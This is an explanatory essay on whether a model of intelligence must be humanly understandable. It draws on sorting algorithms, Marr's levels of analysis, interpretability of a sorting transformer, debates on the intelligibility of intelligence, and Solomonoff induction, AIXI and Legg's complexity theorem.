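# Must a valid model of intelligence be understandable to humans, and what if a machine finds one that is not?

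## What is a model of intelligence, and what counts as understanding one?

A model of intelligence is an account of what a system must do, or must contain, to solve problems across open-ended domains. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy have offered many such accounts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that no existing definition of intelligence is widely accepted. It examines six, which equate intelligence with IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently or predicting accurately. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen asks which definition is most satisfactory (close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple) rather than which is true. A model must go beyond defining intelligence and explain what produces it, and people might or might not be able to understand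 a correct one.

### Where the question comes from

Andy E. Williams, an independent researcher, raised this problem in a 2025 call for two-page papers for a workshop at AGI-2025, a Reykjavik conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle open-ended problems as people do). *Final Notice* (Williams, 2025) advertised the workshop for 10 August, and PhilEvents' *Visualizing AI Alignment* contains the full call. Williams invites contributors to consider an AI that discovers the model by which it works. Williams asks how simple and transparent that model would have to be for the AI to communicate it to people, and what follows if the AI cannot communicate it but can still use it to improve itself.

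The call distinguishes two kinds of model, both of which Williams labels "hypothetical". An axiomatic model is a minimal set of axioms, or principles, that guarantee the ability in any system that satisfies them. A functional model is a minimal set of functions that guarantee the ability when a system carries them out together.

### Axioms, functions and a program that sorts

Sorting a list of numbers illustrates the difference. The axioms are that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. Any program that satisfies both axioms sorts the list, but a programmer who knows only the axioms still has to work out how to write one. A functional model lists the operations that sort the list, such as stepping through the positions, comparing two numbers and swapping them.

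Testing a system against axioms can still reveal a fault when nobody knows how the system works. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests on GPT-4, an older language model. Probability theory requires that the chance of an event happening and the chance of it not happening add up to one. GPT-4's probability judgments systematically broke rules of this sort, in much the same pattern as people's do, though the tests don't identify the cause.

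For a functional model, take the program that Fung (2021), in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, presents. In words, it runs:

```
for each position i from 1 to n:
    for each position j from 1 to n:
        if the number at i is smaller than the number at j:
            exchange the two numbers
```

The algorithm sorts in increasing order, though Fung expects readers to think it cannot be correct because it seems to move large numbers to the front. Given the list 2, 3, 1, the first pass of the outer loop produces 3, 2, 1, which is in decreasing order. The second pass restores the original list, and the third produces 1, 2, 3.

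### A network that sorts is not a model of sorting

A machine can learn to sort without anyone writing such a program. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 150,000 lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The network learned most of the task in about the first hundred training steps. The researchers then had a sorter and all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but the weights don't explain how it sorts. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that anyone who has not interpreted a trained network can name only one "algorithm" for it, the forward pass, which is the whole calculation from input to output.

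Getting from the network to a model takes further work. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides this work into two phases: researchers first find the smallest part of the network responsible for a behaviour, then state the algorithm that part carries out. An earlier researcher, McDougall, had recovered the sorting network's algorithm, which is to write the smallest number in the unsorted list that is larger than the last one written. One component directs the network's attention from the last number written to that next number, and another copies the next number to the output.

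That sentence is a model of sorting that a child could use, but it is coarse. It leaves out two arrangements that Urdshals and Urdshals found in the network's two attention heads (the components that select which inputs to use). The heads later divided the range of numbers between them, but when neighbouring numbers in the training lists lay closer together, one head eventually began to suppress copying instead.

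### What "minimal" depends on

A model is minimal if nothing can be removed from it without losing the ability it explains. Fung's program fails this test because some of its steps are unnecessary. The first pass only moves the largest number to the front, which doesn't help sort the numbers in ascending order, and on each later pass i, every comparison with a position after i is wasted. Fung removes both and arrives at insertion sort, a standard textbook method. For three numbers, this reduces the comparisons from nine to three, but the program is still four lines long. Whether the original was already minimal therefore depends on whether we count lines or comparisons.

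Anyone who calls a model of intelligence minimal has to state what counts as a part and which constructions are allowed. A dispute over a machine-found program shows why. In 2023 the developers of AlphaDev, a system that searches for algorithms by reinforcement learning, published a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 machine instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. They also wrote that a search through roughly 10³² programs had proved that no shorter routine exists. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a routine of 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and another of 15, which has no branches but looks up positions in a small stored table that the instruction count leaves out. Neri's fastest version compiles to 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's took 6% to 29% longer in Neri's benchmarks. The developers' claim that no routine is shorter than 17 instructions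 may still hold for some narrower class of programs.

### Three senses of "valid"

People call a model valid for at least three different reasons, and sorting separates them cleanly.

- **It predicts behaviour.** "This program puts lists in increasing order" predicts every output, and would not help anyone write the program.
- **It suffices to build a working system.** Fung's four lines do. A person could type them in, watch them sort, and remain convinced that they should not.
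- **It explains why the system works.** Fung's proof does this. After pass i, the first i numbers are in order and the i-th is the largest in the whole list. Each further pass inserts one more number into its place among those already in order, so after the last pass the whole list is sorted.

The neuroscientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), describes meeting the difference between these senses in his own work. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum is a large, simple memory for motor skills. He later reflected that even if this was correct, it did not show how to program a mechanical arm. Marr concluded that recording cells or measuring perception describes behaviour without explaining it, and that people who really knew how vision works should be able to program it.

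Machine learning has since weakened the second half of that thought, because developers can now build systems that work but that they cannot explain. A model can also predict what people will do and still be wrong about how they do it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a large general-purpose network may match people on a task while using different representations and a different search strategy.

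### Marr's three levels

Marr's remedy was to ask separately what a system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what it is physically made of. His example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing should cost nothing. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes the procedure as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The register is made of wires and transistors. The sorting examples fit the same scheme.

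| Level | Cash register | Fung's program | Sorting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is computed | Addition | A list in increasing order | A list in increasing order |
| By what procedure | Add digit by digit and carry | Compare every pair of positions, exchange when the number at i is smaller | Write the smallest number larger than the last |
| In what material | Wires and transistors | Any computer that runs it | A computer running the learned weights |

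One level can be clear while another is opaque. In the sorting network, people chose the task and can read every weight, but the procedure was obscure until McDougall worked it out. Large language models are similar, on a much larger scale. As Ku and colleagues note, people specify the training objective, usually predicting the next word or word-fragment, but the algorithms that training produces remain largely opaque.

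We can predict a surprising amount about a system's behavior from the top level alone, without knowing its internal procedure. McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues review, reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

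Fung's program presents the opposite difficulty. A reader can see the procedure and still misjudge what it computes, until the proof connects the two. For this reason, Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio (1981) holds in *Marr's Approach to Vision* that an explanation is complete only if it covers all three levels. Marr himself asked for less than full detail. Physicists describe a gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without an equation for each particle, and need only show that this description agrees in principle with a description of the particles.

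### Grades of understanding

Here, a model is understandable if a person with time, tools and teaching can use it to predict, explain and modify what it describes. People can often do only some of these things.

The easiest part of understanding a program is following each step. Anyone can trace Fung's program on three numbers with a pencil, but many who do will have no idea why the result comes out sorted. Predicting what the program will do without running it is harder. Someone who has worked through Fung's analysis knows in advance that if a list of 100 different numbers is already in order, the program will still make 198 unnecessary exchanges.

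Modifying a system on purpose is harder still, because it requires foreseeing what a change will do. Fung found the program while inventing wrong sorting methods. Changing the range of one loop in a standard program that sorts upwards produced one that sorted downwards, which shocked Fung. The edit was easy, but Fung had not foreseen its effect. The proof later let Fung choose the direction deliberately, by reversing the inequality or interchanging the two loops.

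A person may also understand only how to check a program's output. Checking a sorted list of 100 numbers takes 99 comparisons and a tally to confirm that it contains the same numbers as the input, and the checker does not need to know anything about the program. This gives the checker real but narrow knowledge, because it does not show whether the program will sort the next list correctly. Checking also requires a short and complete standard of success, and there is no agreed standard for intelligence.

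How a model is written also affects whether people can understand it, so a model they can't understand in one notation might be understandable in another. Marr points out that the same number can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and that multiplying is far harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones.

Opacity is relative to a person and a time. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) takes this analysis from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person who does not, at that moment, know all the elements relevant to explaining it. A loan-scoring program can be transparent enough to the bank clerk who enters the data but opaque to the applicant it turns down. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) quotes a definition of the black box problem that also refers to the present, since it concerns reasons that the people involved cannot currently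 understand. An opaque model of intelligence is therefore one that works but that no person can currently understand. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems whose relevant elements a given person cannot come to know with the time, money and computing power available. Evidence that a model is opaque today does not establish that it is essentially opaque.

### Williams's own candidate

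*The Recursive Coherence Principle* (Williams, 2025) describes a functional model of intelligence in which reasoning is movement between concepts. Reasoning is coherent when its steps preserve the relations that give those concepts their meaning. Six internal functions maintain coherence. Evaluation checks whether a step preserves the structure, modelling builds and updates representations, and stability keeps sound structures in place. Adaptation changes steps that have lost coherence, decomposition breaks tangled reasoning into simpler parts, and bridging translates between separate areas of thought or separate agents. Four external functions carry out the movement between concepts: storage, recall, fast intuitive reasoning ("System 1") and slow deliberate reasoning ("System 2").

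This is one independent researcher's proposal, and it is weakly supported. Williams presents the six internal functions as both minimal and sufficient, but his proof of this relies on an earlier paper of his own. The list sits near the top of Marr's levels because it names what a mind must do without specifying the procedures, much as "compare and exchange" does not specify the loops that make a sorting program work. Anyone can test Fung's program by deleting a pass and checking whether it still sorts. An equivalent test of Williams's list would require building a working system from the ten functions and then removing one.

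Williams also claims, in *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model* (2025), that reliable alignment requires such a model. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend and value. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) also requires the system to act consistently with human values even when nobody is monitoring it. People cannot confirm that it does so just by checking the outputs they see.

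## Is intelligence simple enough for people to understand?

People need a model of how an AI system works to understand what produces its outputs, but they might be unable to get one for two different reasons. Intelligence might be a large collection of special-purpose solutions, with no short set of principles to learn. Or the principles might exist but be impossible for people to grasp. These are separate disputes, although writers often conflate them. For example, people can understand every entry in a telephone directory, even though the entries follow from no principle. A theory of intelligence could also fit on one page and still depend on a concept that no human can form.

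### The evidence in 2010

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, ask how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics. They place John McCarthy, a founder of AI, at one extreme. He thought human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first. They place Leda Cosmides and John Tooby at the other extreme. Cosmides and Tooby's work treats human intelligence as a Swiss army knife of special solutions fitted to our particular environment.

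The word "efficient" matters because simple and fully general methods already exist in theory. One, which Salamon and colleagues take from Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, fits easily into 100 lines of Python. Given infinite computing power, it eventually predicts any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. Another, by Marcus Hutter, finds a nearly optimal algorithm for any problem in a class. Its running time stays within five times the best provable bound, plus a constant too large for practical use. Neither method shows whether an equally general one could run on a real computer, or whether that one would be simple.

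The success of general-purpose computers is some evidence that people can understand intelligence, and Salamon and colleagues count it as such. The same machine can handle a payroll and play chess, and engineers understand its design. Theory did not guarantee this success, because it shows that a universal machine can run any program but not how much memory, time and code the program will need. The evidence is weak, though, since a general-purpose computer runs a collection of tricks just as well as it runs an elegant theory.

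David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems limit what any general method can do. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. Half of all possible continuations begin with 0 and half with 1, so on average across all possible worlds, no rule for guessing does better than chance. A rule can do better only in worlds that suit it. Human intelligence might therefore owe its success to special tuning. But Salamon and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that if one sort of intelligence helps with many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity, which they call "general intelligibility".

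Their main evidence comes from animals. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution should be able to produce a cleverer animal by adding more of the brain structures it already has, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits. This shouldn't work if intelligence is a collection of separate tricks, because more of the same structures wouldn't supply new tricks. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it may be fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. They add that nervous systems themselves may have been a very unlikely accident.

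The rest of the evidence is mixed. People are good at seeing and navigating but poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that they tackle new problems using abilities that evolved for older ones. Human culture advanced through general inventions such as the scientific method and specific ones such as potato farming and plastics. AI research has produced both Bayesian networks, a general way to reason about probabilities, and PageRank, Google's specialized method for ranking web pages.

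Salamon and colleagues concluded that this evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility, and called it extremely preliminary. Even the brain-size argument is weaker than it looks, because a larger brain may just have room for more special-purpose knowledge. The correlation between brain size and intelligence suggests that making a brain more capable can be easy, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could understand what the larger brain contains.

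### How the forecasts fared

Salamon and colleagues cared whether people could understand intelligence because they thought AI forecasts depended on it. We can now check several of their expectations against what has happened.

| | If intelligence is intelligible | If it is not | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to powerful AI | A conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradual gains from hardware and accumulated tricks | Larger networks, more data, and methods that developers found largely by trial and error |
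| Role of the brain | Researchers see why the brain works and build on that | Developers copy the brain's heuristics | Networks loosely modelled on neurons learn their own heuristics from data |
| Transparency | Designs clear enough for proofs of safety | Black boxes, too complicated for proofs or advance control | Black boxes |

The record mostly matches what Salamon and colleagues expected if people cannot understand intelligence. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that it plays little role in the daily practice of training networks. But Salamon and colleagues also expected developers to copy the brain and avoid computationally demanding evolutionary search, whereas training searches for heuristics, which is closer to evolutionary search. They also thought that, if intelligence is intelligible,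 superhuman AIs would far outdo people at designing further AIs. The opacity of today's networks doesn't settle whether they were right about this.

Neural networks pass the test of intelligibility that Salamon and colleagues set for animals in 2010, because developers do improve them by adding more of the same structure. AI has turned out to be intelligible by that measure, even though it is not transparent. The 2010 question did not separate the method that produces a mind from what the mind comes to contain.

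### Simple methods and complicated contents

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such contents. He pointed out that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech and vision into programs, and that general methods of search and learning, which exploit growing computing power, had repeatedly outperformed those programs.

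Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a similar division between the code that defines a network and the weights it learns. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. Researchers can inspect every one of the millions of weights that training produces and compute anything they like about the network's activity, but in 2019 Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

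Their argument depends on whether a skill can be compressed into a few rules. A player who follows three rules never loses at tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go (800 moves with 100 options each), so a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Human players have rules of thumb, but no matter which few a player learns, the others would still improve their play a good deal.

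Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with many abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of particular facts that no principle yields. Adults know, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them and that a famous song mentions red ones. When they wrote, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the compressed versions.

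Knowing the learning method also gives people more power to change a system. They can use the architecture, the learning rule and the objective to build variants for other problems, whereas with only the finished weights they can do little except run the task the weights were trained for.

The learning recipe is short enough to look like an understandable model of intelligence only because it leaves out the data, without which it produces no working system. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, raises the question of whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet. With the data included, the recipe is no longer short, and it still explains where a network came from better than it explains how the network recognises a cat.

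A large network can still have a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. The list-sorting network that McDougall analysed follows a rule that fits in a sentence. Lillicrap and Kording say researchers may one day find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly, but that this may also be impossible, or possible only for superhuman AI.

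### Momentum or fitness?

AI safety researchers have argued about the simplicity of intelligence under the name "realism about rationality", a phrase Richard Ngo introduced in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki. It describes a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. In everyday mechanics, the momentum of any object is its mass times its velocity. Fitness, roughly how well an organism reproduces, matters throughout biology, but no short equation gives it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo was sceptical of this mindset.

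Some of those who replied defended the comparison with physics, arguing that a general theory should be simpler than a description of any one case, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth. On this view, the messiness of human brains is not evidence against a clean theory of intelligence in general. Others accepted the comparison with fitness but still wanted a theory, because natural selection explains a great deal about organisms even though fitness is hard to calculate. The participants also disagreed about what the dispute was, which is why Issa Rice's wiki puts "something like" in front of the phrase.

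The argument resumed in the comments on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a defence of mathematical research into what agents are. An anonymous critic objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and never hear about the far larger amount that did not. The critic suggested that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical form. Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments also turn out not to be useful, and that abstract thinking produced Turing machines and information theory. Ngo then wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now endorsed something very close to the view he once criticised. He would also treat sociology and ethics more like physics. His comment gives little argument for his new position, so it is weaker evidence than a result would be.

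### Could there be a physics of learning?

Simon and colleagues offer more that people can test. They argue that a theory of deep learning (learning by neural networks with many layers) is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". Training hides nothing, since the programmer writes down the rule that changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the network's error on its training task, and η, the learning rate, for the size of each step. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which error rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Researchers can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because so many weights interact at once.

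One of the best examples from Simon and colleagues concerns the learning rate. The best rate for a narrow network is normally too high for a wide one, and tuning wide networks is expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote the rate as η₀ × width^c and asked which values of c, together with similar exponents for other settings, keep training useful as the width grows towards infinity. If training neither stalls nor explodes, the features that the network uses either stay frozen or develop. Most tasks require features to develop, which narrows the choice to exponents that allow it. When researchers trained transformers of different widths with these settings, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant, so developers can tune a small model and use the same rate for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory describes the infinite limit and doesn't fully explain why the method works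 so well at realistic sizes.

This is good evidence that people can find principles of method, but it doesn't show that they can do the same for the contents. Learning mechanics is mainly meant to describe coarse averages, and Simon and colleagues compare a theory of every detail to a map the size of the world. They think learning mechanics will be too low-level to explain by itself what a network's parts mean. For that they look to mechanistic interpretability, which they liken to biology and describe as still largely qualitative.

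The two groups also disagree about Marr's comparison to gas in a bottle, which he used to defend simplified descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from as far back as birth. Simon and colleagues apply the comparison to the statistics of training, where it has had successes. They also report regularities in what networks learn from, such as similar patterns of word frequencies across languages, and signs that different networks develop similar representations. If those regularities are extensive enough, what networks learn may be more compressible than Lillicrap and Kording feared, though Simon and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how far the similarity between networks extends.

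### Are some explanations closed to people?

Even if a short theory of intelligence exists, people might be unable to understand it. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He compares our position with that of a rat that cannot solve a maze because the solution depends on prime numbers. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, called this condition "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

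The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with other animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. An explanation might need more memory or speed than a brain has, but computers can supply both.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a similar case from the claim that human intelligence is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough memory and time. People can also group details into larger units, as chess players turn a long series of moves into a strategy. A person with pen and paper might still model a system too complex to hold in their head, so the essay treats the remaining limit as purely quantitative.

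### Does carrying out every step amount to understanding?

The pen-and-paper argument shows less than it seems to. To produce one word-fragment by hand from a language model with a billion weights, a person would have to do roughly one multiplication for each weight. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, this would take about 32 years. Even if they made no mistakes, they would have the right word-fragment but not know why the network produced it.

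Following the steps gives the person little understanding, as with tracing Fung's program. They can predict the next output only by doing the whole calculation again, and they can't foresee what changing a weight would do.

*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding, in which people who understand something better can produce more information about it from less that they have memorised. The person doing the multiplications lacks this ability because they need all billion weights. Someone who knows McDougall's rule for the sorting network needs only that one sentence to say what the network should do with a new list.

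Deutsch could fairly reply that following the steps is only the start of an investigation. The person can also experiment, altering weights and comparing results until a pattern appears. But the argument then depends on more than Turing-completeness, because a person could carry out by hand every step in the thinking of a mind that has concepts humans lack, and still not acquire those concepts. To rule out McGinn's closure, Deutsch also needs the claim that people can form any concept an explanation requires. The theory of computation doesn't prove that claim, but the history of science gives it some support, since physicists now work comfortably with ideas, such as curved space-time, that nobody had a few centuries ago.

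Some systems may have no explanation simpler than the steps they go through. Salamon and colleagues take a theorem by Manuel Blum to suggest that the fastest way to predict certain physical processes is to let them run. A superhuman mind would be no more able than a human one to find a shortcut for those processes.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI will exceed human understanding in two ways. For some decisions, nobody will be able to give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. Other decisions will have an accurate explanation that no person completely understands, which he calls incomprehensibility.

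He illustrates the trade-off with a network that judges mortgage applications on 100 features. An explanation that gives only the two most important features is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. One that lists all 100 with the network's weights is accurate but not much use.

Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If explaining a decision means compressing it without loss, some decisions will have no short explanation. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to all possible strings, most of which look like random noise. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that an intelligent system succeeds only where its world has regularities, and regularities make compression possible. Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example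 supports his conclusion better, because it shows why a capable system might need many facts that no rule can compress.

People also don't usually demand complete accuracy from an explanation. In Yampolskiy's chess example, a program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves the decision correct without describing any of the program's weights. Yampolskiy replies that some proofs will be too long or complex for people to follow, which may well be true.

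In another argument, Yampolskiy compares people to machines with fixed memory. Such a machine, called a finite automaton, cannot check whether brackets match when they may nest to any depth, but a machine with expandable memory can. The finite automaton fails because it can count only up to a limit. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence is similar, since human short-term memory holds about seven items and a machine's might hold a trillion. But people can expand their memory with paper, and he concedes that, given infinite time, they would belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence. He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to Arthur Charlesworth's theorem about agents comprehending themselves. To apply Gödel's theorem, he maps AI decisions onto mathematical conjectures, and he admits that the mapping may not preserve their meaning.

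This makes a practical limit on human understanding plausible. An explanation could take longer to absorb than a person has before making a decision, or longer than a lifetime. But none of this shows that people can never understand a particular truth about intelligence.

### The case that people can understand intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, but they are more hopeful about understanding intelligence. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "Probably" to the question *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* They give their reasons at greater length in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the same site.

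Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life, and as late as 1903 Lord Kelvin wrote of a "vital principle". Claims that science will never explain something have a poor record. That record is somewhat selective, because solved mysteries make better stories than unsolved ones, but it does show that our failure to understand something now is weak evidence that we never will.

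Their argument from regularity bears more directly on intelligence. Fire happens in many places in similar ways, which suggests a common cause that people can study. Bees can build hives but not dams, while humans with much the same genes have made both handaxes and nuclear reactors, so evolution did not have to add a new brain area for each invention. Lillicrap and Kording give a rough upper limit on what evolution did have to specify. The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that is redundant or unrelated to the brain. This supports the idea of a compact method for building a mind that learns, but it doesn't limit what that mind then learns from the world.

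Yudkowsky and Soares also think that ordinary human behaviour has more structure than neuroscience has captured. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, so some stable calculation must be producing it. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. Her knowledge shows that a pattern exists, but because it is mostly implicit, it doesn't show whether anyone can state that pattern.

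Lastly, they point to progress people have already made. Computer scientists have exact accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and of how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis. Programmers wrote Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, by hand and can explain how each part contributes to its superhuman play. Deep Blue shows that superhuman performance need not be opaque, though it is too narrow a system to show that general intelligence can be equally transparent.

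Yudkowsky and Soares concede that scientists might still find ChatGPT hard to understand after decades of study, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. They compare it with a burning log. People may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will float away first as an ember, but they understand fire well enough to start, control and use it. The comparison works for the general principles of intelligence, but it is less reassuring about a particular AI system, where a single unusual behaviour can matter far more than a single ember.

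## Would the smallest model of problem-solving be easy to understand?

Yudkowsky and Soares were optimistic partly because computer scientists have exact definitions of simplicity. The best known is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A one-line program can print "01" half a million times, so that million-digit string has very low complexity. For a million coin flips, there is almost never a program much shorter than the list of results. Switching programming languages changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. That amount hardly matters for a large object, but it can matter a lot for a model of a few lines.

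Mathematicians can use this measure to ask how short a general model of problem-solving could be, and whether a short one would help anyone understand how problem-solving works.

### A complete model on one line

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method, which researchers now call Solomonoff induction, for predicting the next item in a sequence. It considers every program that could have produced the digits so far, and it trusts short programs more than long ones. The weight of a string of digits x is

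```
M(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|)    for every program p whose output begins with x
```

Here |p| is the length of a program in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight, and Σ adds up the weights. To predict the next digit, the method compares the total weight of x followed by 0 with the total weight of x followed by 1.

Suppose the digits so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, and the only candidates are a 10-bit program that prints 01 forever and a 15-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. (These lengths are invented.) The shorter program gets 32 times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply because they assume every continuation is equally likely, while Solomonoff's method gives more weight to sequences that short programs can print.

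The method learns quickly if a short program generates the true sequence. If that program is 10 bits long, the sequence has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰, however long it runs. The weight at least halves each time the method gives the actual next digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 10 times.

Marcus Hutter extended this method from prediction to action. At every step his ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It chooses its action at step k as follows:

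```
next action = argmax   Σ   ...  max   Σ    [r(k) + ... + r(m)]  Σ  2^(-|q|)
               a(k)   e(k)      a(m) e(m)                       q
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- Each q is a program that could be the agent's environment. It must turn the actions into the percepts that the agent has received so far, followed by one possible future. As before, short programs get more weight.
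- The bracket adds up the rewards r in that future, from the present step k to the last step m that the plan covers.
- Each Σ over e takes account of all the percepts that might follow an action, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. They alternate because a later choice can depend on what has happened in the meantime.
- The "argmax" returns the action that begins the best plan.

A patient reader can learn what every term means, but nobody can compute the result. The sum over q requires finding all the programs that produce the right output, and some programs run forever without producing any more of it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. A computer can keep running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it is to the answer.

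AIXI therefore belongs at Marr's top level. It specifies what an ideal problem-solver would compute but gives no procedure that any machine could finish. In most situations, even someone who understands the whole formula can't use it to work out what AIXI would do next.

### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a method that a computer can run could be just as elegant and general. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that none can be. This holds even though the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, faces only sequences that some program can print, and counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

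Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. A predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if a million random digits come first. But every predictor also fails completely on some sequence, which can be constructed by running the predictor and making each digit the opposite of its guess. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then repeats the last digit gets every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong.

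| Step | Digits so far | Guess | Actual next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

A simple predictor can be wrong at every step on 1, 0, 1, 0…, a pattern that most children would spot. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last digit would get every digit after the first right. But if its first guess is 0, it is wrong at every step on 1, 1, 1, 1…. Combining the two produces a third predictor, which also has a sequence on which it is always wrong. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help either, because the sequence can always continue with the digit that the predictor rates less likely, and the predictor then does no better than a coin flip.

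The sequence the predictor fails to learn is barely more complex than the predictor, since the program that generates it consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. Legg concludes in Theorem 4.3 that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. He extends the result to reinforcement learning, because an agent that seeks rewards has to predict them.

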